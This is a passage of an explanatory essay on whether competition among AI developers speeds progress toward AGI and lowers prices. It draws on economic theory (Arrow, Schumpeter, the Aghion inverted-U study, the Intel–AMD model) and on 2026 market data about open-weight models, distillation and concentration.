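# Does stronger competition in AI speed progress toward AGI and superintelligence, and does it lower prices?

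## What is being claimed, and what "competition" means

Companies that develop large AI models compete on capability, price and how freely customers may use the models. Three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in late 2026. Several dozen others follow, many of them Chinese, and some of these publish their best models for anyone to download. Many people believe the followers benefit the public, because cheap rivals push the leaders to invent faster and charge less.

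Supporters make this claim with little qualification. In an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, wrote that competition from downloadable models "spurs innovation, drives down costs" and spreads the benefits of AI across the economy. A week earlier, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a very large downloadable model. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, similarly told Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that open models lower costs and drive innovation.

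The leading AI companies have sometimes agreed that competition speeds them up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at problem solving and cost far less to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He also looked forward to bringing the world "AGI and beyond", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

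Altman's post is weaker evidence than it looks. Pulling up a release means publishing a model sooner when it already exists or nearly does, which can happen without any research going faster. He also wrote that OpenAI would "obviously" deliver much better models, so he presumably expected them with or without DeepSeek. The signatories of the July letter, who do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, also have interests of their own. Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells chips to nearly everyone in the field and gains when more organisations run models.

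### The terms

A language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to a request. Its developer first trains it by feeding it enormous quantities of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. Training is expensive, but the developer pays for it once per model. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and each request takes computing power. Developers charge for inference by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word.

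Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer or one of its partners and never get a copy of the model. Anyone with enough computers can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but the training recipe usually still stays private. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the software foundation Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

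Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all such work. It is unclear whether either will arrive at a definite moment. In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter to his readers, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) argued that AI will progress continuously with "no single finish line", and that a company's announcement of AGI would be mostly a marketing event. If he is right, moving faster toward AGI can only mean that the best models improve more in a given month or year. Outsiders can observe that rate of improvement even if he is wrong.

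### Four propositions

The popular claim runs together at least four propositions:

1. Competition makes the best models in the world improve faster.
2. Competition makes AI spread faster through firms and households.
3. Competition lowers the price of a given level of ability.
4. Competition lowers the total amount that people and firms pay for AI.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, if the price of a token falls by 90% and customers respond by giving the model longer jobs that use twenty times as many tokens, the price of ability has fallen sharply but the customer's bill has doubled. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raises the possibility that the effective cost of using AI may rise because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use so many more tokens per task.

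AI can also spread without any progress in the most advanced models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Airbnb's chief executive described as "fast and cheap" in remarks quoted in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. This adoption may save Airbnb money, but it brings AGI no closer unless the revenue or knowledge it produces is used to advance AI. Models can also advance before most people can use them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the world on one widely used index in October 2026, when only selected users had access to it.

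Supporters make different claims. The signatories of the July letter argue mostly for wide use and low cost. They write that "one frontier AI model" will not settle American leadership, and they mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the same summer, comes closer to a claim about the frontier. It argues that the best American response to strong foreign competition is to innovate faster, and that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to do so. It supports this by analogy with electric cars, where it says American tariffs on Chinese vehicles have meant higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home. The analogy is suggestive but may not hold for AI, because American carmakers were trying to catch up with Chinese ones, whereas the leading American AI developers are ahead,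 and a firm that is ahead may respond to pressure differently from one that is behind.

### Three meanings of stronger competition

"Competition", like "progress", is an imprecise term. It often means the number of firms. The OECD counted 9 developers working on language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, so customers who dislike one offer have many others.

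Most of those 47 are irrelevant, though, to a customer whose problem only two or three of their models can solve. For that customer, competition depends on how close the rivals are in ability. A developer whose nearest rival is two years behind can charge much more, and take longer over its next model, than one whose nearest rival is two weeks behind.

Competition can also mean that entry or imitation is easy. An incumbent may behave well because a newcomer could appear, even if none has yet. Economists call such a market contestable. In AI, the ease of imitation depends on things like published methods, staff who change employers, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Ng thought knowledge moved fast in China's open ecosystem but slowly in the United States, where developers kept their methods secret and paid huge sums to hire each other's staff.

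These can move in opposite directions. Over the period in which the OECD's count of developers rose about fivefold, the distance between open and closed models did not shrink to match. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long before each major open release a public closed model had first reached the same score. The answer was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3 two years later. There were many more firms, and the open challenger was slightly further behind. (Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cut the figure to 64 days in November 2026, so this is no steady trend either.)

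Fierce rivalry can reduce the number of firms. Ng described Chinese developers undercutting each other's prices and poaching each other's customers, and he expected many to fail but thought the survivors would be strong. Imitation can also get easier while independent entry gets harder. American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in computing power, according to Brookings. Yet the Chinese companies have come close to American performance through more efficient designs and, to some extent, distillation.

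### The market in late 2026

The leading AI models score close together, and their ranking can change within weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. At the end of September 2026, Google tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, which put it back among the top three developers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Before that, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new closed model above its cheaper Flash class. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Three weeks after that, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored one point higher than Carbon but ranked third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These rankings cover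 models that outsiders can test. The models that developers hold back may be stronger and may rank in a different order.

Behind the three come Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the makers of open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on the index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Companies that trail overall can be ahead on particular tasks. On an October test of office-style knowledge work, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 all scored above Gemini 4 Carbon, which then ranked first on the index. Amazon joined the makers of strong open models on 1 December with Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

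Economists often measure how concentrated such a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of sales, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the largest firm then loses 10 percentage points to each of two newcomers, the shares are 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, and the HHI falls to 900 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 2,400. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

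Mingdeng Du, an economist at Wuhan University, estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) that the index for the sale of language-model inference falls by more than half in three years.

| Quarter | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024, first | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2024, third | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| 2025, first | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026, first | 2,086 | 4.8 |

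Concentration fell because OpenAI lost market share. Du puts its share at 65 per cent at the start and 34 per cent at the end. Squaring those shares gives 4,225 of the original 4,558 points and 1,156 of the final 2,086. The rest of the market contributes more points than it used to because some of OpenAI's rivals have become large. DeepSeek, for example, went from nothing to 13 per cent in 18 months. The four biggest firms together still held 81 per cent at the end, down from about 95. The decline also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 204 in the last.

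Du concludes that the market has gone from highly to moderately concentrated and is correcting itself. The second label assumes a cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. US competition authorities lowered their cut-off to 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines, and by that standard the market of early 2026 is still highly concentrated. The market shares are also uncertain because Du had no data on sales volumes and inferred them from proxies, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

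Measuring size by tokens processed gives a very different ranking. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. These figures measure usage rather than sales, and tokens from a top closed model cost many times as much as tokens from a cheap open one. OpenRouter's users are also more likely than most to look for low prices. Together, the figures suggest that cheap models do a large volume of routine work while a few closed models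 earn much of the money.

The OECD measures competition without using market shares. Its economists plot every available model by price and quality, and define the "AI economic frontier" as the models for which no other model of the same or higher quality costs less. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. This is good evidence of rivalry in what customers can buy, but it doesn't show that eight companies can build the most capable model, since a modest model can be on the frontier if it is cheap enough.

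There is much less rivalry further up the supply chain. Developers need specialised chips and data centres to train or run models, and most rent at least some of these from cloud companies. According to the OECD, in 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market. Nvidia's share alone implies an HHI of at least 8,100. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that this upstream bottleneck will probably stay concentrated.

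The OECD's economists warn that control of such inputs could undo the competition among models. A company that owns the cloud, a model and the office software people already use can favour its own model, sell the three as a bundle and make switching expensive, even as the list price of tokens falls. Open weights do not remove the dependence on these inputs. Kimi K3 is free to download, but few can afford to run it themselves. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that the model is so large that running it well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

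### Compared with what?

Each of the four propositions compares the actual world with one that has less competition, which nobody can observe, so a trend in the actual world settles little. In August 2026 OpenAI announced large price cuts on two models and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. Liu (2026) reported these changes under the headline *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. The headline may well be right, but Weinbach had judged in July that GPT-5.6 Luna, the model with the deeper cut, was already the cheapest option, ahead of Kimi K3. Lower running costs or a wish for more customers could also explain a cut.

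Falling prices alone don't show that a market is competitive, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose nobody will pay more than $20 for a product, and demand rises steadily as the price drops. A monopolist then earns most by charging halfway between $20 and its cost per unit. If better engineering cuts that cost from $10 to $2, the monopolist lowers its price from $15 to $11, while firms in perfect competition would lower theirs from $10 to $2. The effect of competition is the gap between the two prices, $5 at first and $9 later, and someone who saw only one of the price series could not calculate it.

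The same difficulty affects the claim about research, where it is harder to overcome. The best models have improved quickly while competition was growing, but spending, chips and methods were growing too. Part of that spending is a response to rivals, so one cannot simply subtract it. There is also no one obvious "less competitive world" to compare with. It might have a single developer with all the chips and talent, the same three leaders with no open-weight models behind them, or as many firms as today with much better-kept secrets. AI might advance faster in one of these worlds than it does now and slower in another.

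## Why rivalry can raise or lower spending on research

A firm pays for research when it expects its profit with the invention to exceed its profit without it by more than the research costs. Rivalry can lower both profits, and economists have disagreed since the 1940s about which it lowers more.

### The profits a monopolist already has

Kenneth Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares two industries that could use the same invention, a cheaper way of making a product. One is a monopoly that newcomers cannot enter, and only the monopolist can invent. In the other, many producers compete, and an outside inventor licenses the method to them for a royalty on each unit.

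Suppose again that a product's unit cost falls from $10 to $2, and that it sells one unit for every dollar its price is below $20. The invention leads the monopolist to cut its price from $15 to $11, which raises its sales from 5 units to 9 and its profit from $25 to $81, a gain of $56. In the competitive industry, producers charge $10 and sell 10 units. The inventor can charge them a royalty of up to $8 a unit, or $80 in total, because they would go back to the old method if the royalty were any higher.

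The inventor and the monopolist earn almost the same from the new method, but the monopolist gives up $25 it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. Arrow proved that the inventor gains more than the monopolist whatever the size of the invention. The difference in dollars is greatest for large inventions, where it equals the monopolist's entire previous profit, but the proportional difference is greatest for small ones, which in this example are worth nearly twice as much to the inventor as to the monopolist.

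Arrow used "monopoly" narrowly. He saw a firm that leads temporarily because of an earlier innovation, and that newcomers can displace, as closer to competition. By that definition, none of the leading AI developers is a monopolist. His argument is a good reason to expect slower progress from a single protected developer, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when a market with three strong rivals gets a fourth.

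The argument also works better for cheaper production methods than for better products. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one gains more from the invention than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller if, and only if, the new product is better than the old one. The newcomer has to win customers from a rival that can cut its price, whereas the monopolist sets both prices. New AI models are often better as well as cheaper, so this exception could matter.

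### The profits an inventor hopes for

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that market power helps innovation. Research costs money before it earns any, and it often fails. A project that costs $40 million and succeeds half the time is worth starting only if success would bring in more than $80 million. If rivals can copy the result at once and push the price down to the cost of production, success brings in nothing to pay for the research, so nobody starts the project. Some people now make the same argument about AI developers.

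Later economists built this into models of growth. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model, each new product destroys the profits of the one before, and firms that expect to lose their profits this way invest less. Noahpinion's *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth* gives the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, whose minicomputers became obsolete soon after personal computers arrived.

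Arrow accepted part of Schumpeter's argument. His comparison left out the difficulty of stopping others from using an invention without paying, and he conceded that a monopoly might keep more of an invention's value than a competitive firm could. He called this the "only ground" for thinking that monopoly gives a stronger incentive to invent, and said one must still weigh it against the replacement effect. The two arguments are compatible because Arrow's is about profits before the invention and Schumpeter's is about profits after it.

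### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both arguments in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose level firms earn 10 each, a leader earns 60 and a laggard earns 0. Pulling ahead is then worth 50 to a level firm, and catching up is worth 10 to a laggard. If stronger rivalry cuts the level firms' profit to 0, pulling ahead is worth 60 and catching up is worth nothing. If the level firms instead collude fully and split the 60 a leader would earn, pulling ahead and catching up are each worth 30.

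| Profit of each level firm | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (full collusion) | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 (no collusion) | 60 | 0 |

Rivalry therefore pushes level firms to do more research and laggards to do less. Aghion and colleagues call the first the "escape-competition effect" and the second the Schumpeterian effect. The table shows only immediate profits, but in the full model a laggard does some research even in the last row, because catching up gives it a chance to pull ahead later.

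Which effect dominates depends on how often firms are level. When rivalry is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and laggards have a strong reason to catch up, so firms in most industries are level at any given moment. More rivalry then mostly affects level firms, and innovation rises. When rivalry is fierce, one level firm soon pulls ahead and the laggard is slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, so more rivalry mostly affects laggards, and innovation falls. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

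The model produces an inverted U only when the rate at which laggards catch up for free by copying is in a middle range. If that rate is high relative to the leader's profit, firms are level so often that more rivalry always raises innovation. If it is very low, more rivalry always lowers innovation. Even in the middle range, the inverted U can be shallow. With a leader's profit of 0.25 and a copying rate of 0.2, in the model's units, the innovation rate is 0.555 under full collusion and 0.554 with no collusion, and it peaks between them at 0.566, only about 2 per cent higher than at either extreme.

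The model assumes that as soon as a leader advances another step, its rival learns the previous one for free. The gap stays the same, so the leader never does research. This assumption fits AI badly, because real leaders keep doing research, as Google did after Gemini 4 Carbon took first place.

### Races for a single prize

The usual worry in the models so far is that firms do too little research, but patent-race models show how they could do too much. Suppose a patent worth $100 million goes to whichever firm invents something first, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending. Two equal firms will each spend $25 million, because beyond that point another dollar of spending adds less than a dollar to a firm's expected winnings. Ten equal firms will each spend only $9 million, but total spending will be $90 million instead of $50 million.

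The extra $40 million benefits society only if the invention arrives sooner or turns out better. A firm that spends more improves its own chance of winning mainly by reducing its rivals' chances, which does not benefit society. If ten firms run the same experiments in secret and finish only a week earlier than two would have, most of the extra money is wasted.

Some duplication is useful, though. Arrow pointed out that early in a line of research nobody knows which approach will work, so it is good to try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. He added that each decision about what to try next should draw on everything learned so far. That requires projects to share information freely, which competing firms have a reason to prevent. Ten rivals may therefore be much more useful if they try different ideas than if they all try the same one, and we can't tell which they are doing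 from the number of rivals alone.

A race can also make an established monopolist spend more than Arrow's argument implies, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year, and that if a newcomer patents a competing product, the two will earn $30 million each. The patent is worth $30 million a year to the newcomer but $70 million to the monopolist, which would lose that much if the newcomer won. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this incentive to patent first.

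In today's AI market, rivals usually match a leading model within months and several developers can sell similar models at once, so the market is not much like a patent race. But a developer might believe that the first company to reach AGI or superintelligence will gain a permanent lead. It would then behave as if it were in a patent race, even if the belief is false, and might cut safety work to win.

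### The evidence from British industry

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, grouped into 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. This gave 354 combinations of industry and year. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin after deducting the cost of capital, so an industry with a 5 per cent margin scores 0.95.

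They then compared each industry with itself over time, after removing changes common to all industries in a given year. Innovation can itself affect margins, since a successful inventor may earn more, so they also used changes in competition caused by government policy: the Thatcher privatisations, the European single market and the interventions of the British competition authority.

Both methods gave an inverted U. In Aghion and colleagues' preferred version, the curve peaks at a margin of about 5 per cent, which was also the typical margin in the data. It implies about 36 per cent fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10 per cent than at the peak, and about 31 per cent fewer at 1 per cent. As the model also predicted, firms in more competitive industries were further apart in productivity, and the curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer in productivity. When Aghion and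 colleagues replaced patents with research spending, which far fewer firms reported, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

The data covered a narrow range of competition and included nothing close to a monopoly. The least competitive case was office and computing machinery in 1973, with a margin of 13 per cent. The Sling's *Deciphering the Meaning of This Year’s Nobel Prize in Economics* nevertheless cites the left side of the curve as evidence that monopolists stifle innovation.

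After Aghion and Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, looked at the study again in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). He suspected that the U was an artefact of fitting a quadratic curve, which has to turn down after it flattens even if the real relationship only levels off. The published curve also seemed to him to miss many of the points where competition was strongest. He doubted that patents measure innovation or that margins measure competition, and thought any effect should take longer than a year to appear.

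Six days later he withdrew part of this. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he fitted a more flexible curve to the data, with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. The second line could rise, stay flat or fall, and it fell in all 4,000 curves he simulated from the fitted model. The apparent misfit had come from a graph that left out the adjustments for each industry.

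He still rejected the broader conclusion. There are few observations at the competitive end, and the downward slope there depends on how a couple of industries' patents were counted. Some patterns baffled him, such as the large number of furniture patents. In his final note, *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), he wrote that the U is robust only because the analysis forces every industry's curve to have the same shape. This is a serious problem for applying the curve to AI, which was not among the 17 industries and could have a curve of a different shape.

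In the United States, by contrast, Hashmi (2013), in an article also called *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. He used patents and margins from American manufacturers, with exchange rates as the outside source of changes in competition. He showed that firms in British industries were closer together in technology than firms in American ones, and that a modified version of the 2005 model can explain the different results on that basis, though he noted that differences in the data might also be responsible. Either way, the peak of the British curve does not show how much competition is best in general.

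### Intel without AMD

Studies that compare many industries have trouble measuring innovation and separating the effects of competition from those of other differences between industries. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) instead examines a single market from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. In this market, innovation can be measured with processor speed tests instead of patents. The market also resembles AI in some ways. Progress was fast, two companies did nearly all of the work, and AMD kept up with Intel, sometimes selling the faster chip, while spending about a quarter as much on research.

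AMD competed with Intel throughout the period, so nobody could observe Intel without it. Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market to simulate that case. In every quarter of the model, each firm chooses a price and a research budget. If its research succeeds, its processor becomes 20 per cent better. A larger budget makes success more likely, and a firm that is behind gets more from the same budget because it can learn from the leader. Customers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have, expecting later ones to be better and cheaper.

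They chose the model's parameters so that it matched the data on prices, market shares, speeds, research spending and the age of the processors people owned, and then removed AMD from the model.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | 59.9% | 62.4% | 86.9% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $6,672 million |
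| Average price | $194 | $297 | $44 |

Innovation in processors would have been 4.2 per cent faster without AMD. Processors do not wear out, so even as a monopolist, Intel would have had to keep improving them to persuade existing owners to buy again, and it could have charged a great deal for each upgrade. Price competition from AMD reduced what Intel earned from each upgrade, and so its reward for research.

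Consumers would still have been worse off without AMD, by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have outweighed the faster progress. But the total of consumers' benefits and firms' profits would have been about 1 per cent higher under the monopoly.

Without a rival, Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together, but its processors would have improved only 4.2 per cent faster. So research spending is a poor measure of progress, and a rival can reduce spending a lot while hardly affecting progress. With or without a rival, spending would also have been far below the level that was best for society, whereas companies in patent-race models spend too much.

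Goettler and Gordon also simulated a market in which Intel had some of the customers to itself. AMD had accused Intel of arranging this by rewarding computer makers that used only Intel chips, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims. Innovation was fastest when AMD could not reach half of the market, and consumers did best, by a small margin, when it could not reach 40 per cent. This is also an inverted U, but it has a different cause from the one in the 2005 model.

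The result that a monopoly innovates faster is sensitive to the market's characteristics. It reverses under each of these conditions:

- Many customers are buying for the first time. A monopolist can sell to them without improving its product, so it does less research, while two rivals do more in order to win them.
- Customers care a lot about quality and little about price. The preferences that Goettler and Gordon estimated for processor buyers were far from this.
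- Followers learn from leaders, but only moderately. With 30 to 40 per cent of the estimated amount of learning, two equal firms innovate faster than a monopoly, by up to 11 per cent. With the full amount or none, the monopoly is faster.
- Firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce tomorrow's. Two firms then innovate about 2 per cent faster than one.

With no learning at all, the simulated market is much like a race. Two equal firms start with what Goettler and Gordon call "a fierce battle for supremacy", spending very heavily on research and earning low margins. One eventually falls so far behind that it gives up, and the winner then slows down. The average rate of innovation over the whole simulation is tied with one other arrangement for the lowest, although anyone who measured it only during the battle would conclude that competition speeds innovation up.

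The 4.2 per cent difference is small for a calculation that depends on so many assumptions, and a formal statistical test rejected the model, as usually happens with models of this kind. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AMD did little to speed up processors than that AMD slowed them down. The estimated effect on prices is more credible because it is much larger.

### Placing AI developers on the curve

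To tell whether more competition would speed up AI developers, one would need to know how much more a clear leader earns than one of several level rivals, and for how long. One would also need to know how much it costs followers to catch up, whether leaders gain by extending their lead, and how much customers will pay for quality. Counting developers does not answer these questions. Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a similar point in *What Competition Scholars Should Know About the 2025 Economics Nobel*, arguing that what matters is whether new innovators can challenge incumbents.

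The British study's measure of competition would not help much with AI. A developer that spends more than it earns has a negative margin, so it would score above 1, the value meant to indicate perfect competition, even though it may just be investing ahead of its revenue.

Goettler and Gordon's conditions point in both directions for AI. Many customers are still new, and some will pay far more for the best model, which favours competition. But followers have come close to the leaders with much smaller budgets. If they did so by learning a great deal from the leaders, as AMD did, that favours concentration. The effect of durability is harder to judge. Customers buy tokens and use them up, so a closed developer does not compete with its own past sales as Intel did. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely. Closed developers must stay ahead of a growing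 stock of these models, which gives them a reason to improve much like Intel's.

Current profits may also matter less in AI than the theory assumes. In the earlier example, level rivals earn 10 each and a lead is worth 60. If a developer instead expects a lead in AGI to be worth 6,000, it gains 5,990 by pulling ahead, or 6,000 if rivalry has driven current profits to zero. The escape-competition effect almost disappears because current profits are so small compared with the value of the lead. For such a developer, competition matters mainly because a close rival might win or a price war might leave too little money for research.

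Despite these gaps, some commentators have already applied the inverted U to AI. Noahpinion sees the "neck and neck" effect in the huge sums AI companies spend, but notes that some studies have failed to find an inverted U. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) argues that the United States and China are about as evenly matched as in "the theory's best case", that this explains the fall in AI prices in 2025, and that innovation will decline if either country pulls clearly ahead.

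AI World misreads the curve's horizontal axis, which shows how intense competition is, not how close the rivals are. In the 2005 model, firms are level most often when competition is weakest, and the average gap between them grows as competition increases. AI World also puts the two countries both on the steep part of the curve and at the best case, which is impossible because the best case is the peak, where the curve is flat.

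The economic model does support a weaker version of the argument. In industries where firms tend to be closer together, the peak is higher and comes at a greater intensity of competition, so close rivals can benefit from more competition than distant rivals can. But the rivals in the model are firms, and the closest rivals of each leading American developer are the other two. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about two months behind the closed ones in November 2026. If that makes its developer a laggard as the economic model defines one, fiercer price competition would push the three American leaders to do more research and discourage the Chinese company from catching up.

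## Whether cheap imitation weakens the reward for leading

Followers in AI can often catch up cheaply. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3, the late-2024 model on which it built R1. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a weaker model. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, call this "fast following" and expect it to last. If they are right, developers may see less reason to pay for the next advance, because others could soon match it for far less.

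These two figures exaggerate the difference. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that outside analysts have questioned it. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research behind it.

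### Why following costs less

Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less computing power each year. Goldstein and Salib rely on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $770 million in three months and $350 million in a year. Better methods therefore explain why old models are cheap to match, but not how followers with small budgets get within a few months of the leader.

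Diminishing returns explain more of the small gap between leaders and followers. A model's prediction error falls slowly as its developer adds computing power. Suppose ten times as much computing power cuts the error by 11 per cent. A follower that uses a tenth of the leader's computing power then has an error about 12 per cent higher, which many customers will not notice. The same relationship makes leading expensive, because a developer has to multiply its spending to get clearly ahead.

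Followers also save on failed experiments. Some developers publish their methods, and Nvidia has released the training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models. Even a leader that publishes nothing shows others which approach works. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached its score. The newsletter Interconnects attributes that timing to how quickly DeepSeek switched to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

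A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model by distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Taboga. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. The companies still dispute the matter. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to its own architecture, not to copying existing models. Even if that is true, Moonshot could still have used some of Claude's answers in training.

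American developers tightened their defences against distillation, and for about three months from late July, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 sees Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, as a counterexample. The evidence is weak because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier, and outsiders do not know how well the defences worked.

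Distillation has technical limits too. A model trained only to imitate learns from the situations its teacher gets into, but its own mistakes lead it into different ones. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^T, which is 1 per cent for ten steps and 63 per cent for a thousand. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, also teaches it to recover from its mistakes. Leading developers also now hide much of their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Taboga considers it an open question how much distillation can transfer. A follower can distil first and then do its own reinforcement learning, so these limits probably slow followers more than they stop them.

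A company can imitate another developer by hosting its open-weight model, without paying to train it. Competition among hosts can therefore push the price of using the model down to roughly the cost of renting the chips. The leading developers keep their own weights private, so these low prices hurt them only once an open model is nearly as good as theirs.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's count, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. An estimate made just after a big open release will therefore show a smaller lag than one made just before.

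The gap also depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, but the data end in May and so exclude Kimi K3. Interconnects estimated in July that K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months, a debated figure, to perhaps three to five.

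The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident. If so, the general indexes may understate how far followers lag on new problems that customers give them.

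Estimates of how the gap has changed also conflict. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, found that it was widest, at nearly ten months, when V3 was released a few weeks earlier. It put the gap at two to three and a half months by mid-2026. A single release can change the gap sharply, so the trend depends heavily on which releases are compared.

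These estimates all compare released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the gap between released models matters more for the reward from customers, because customers don't pay for models they can't use.

### The argument that imitation reduces investment

The argument against cheap imitation has four steps:

1. Building the best model is expensive.
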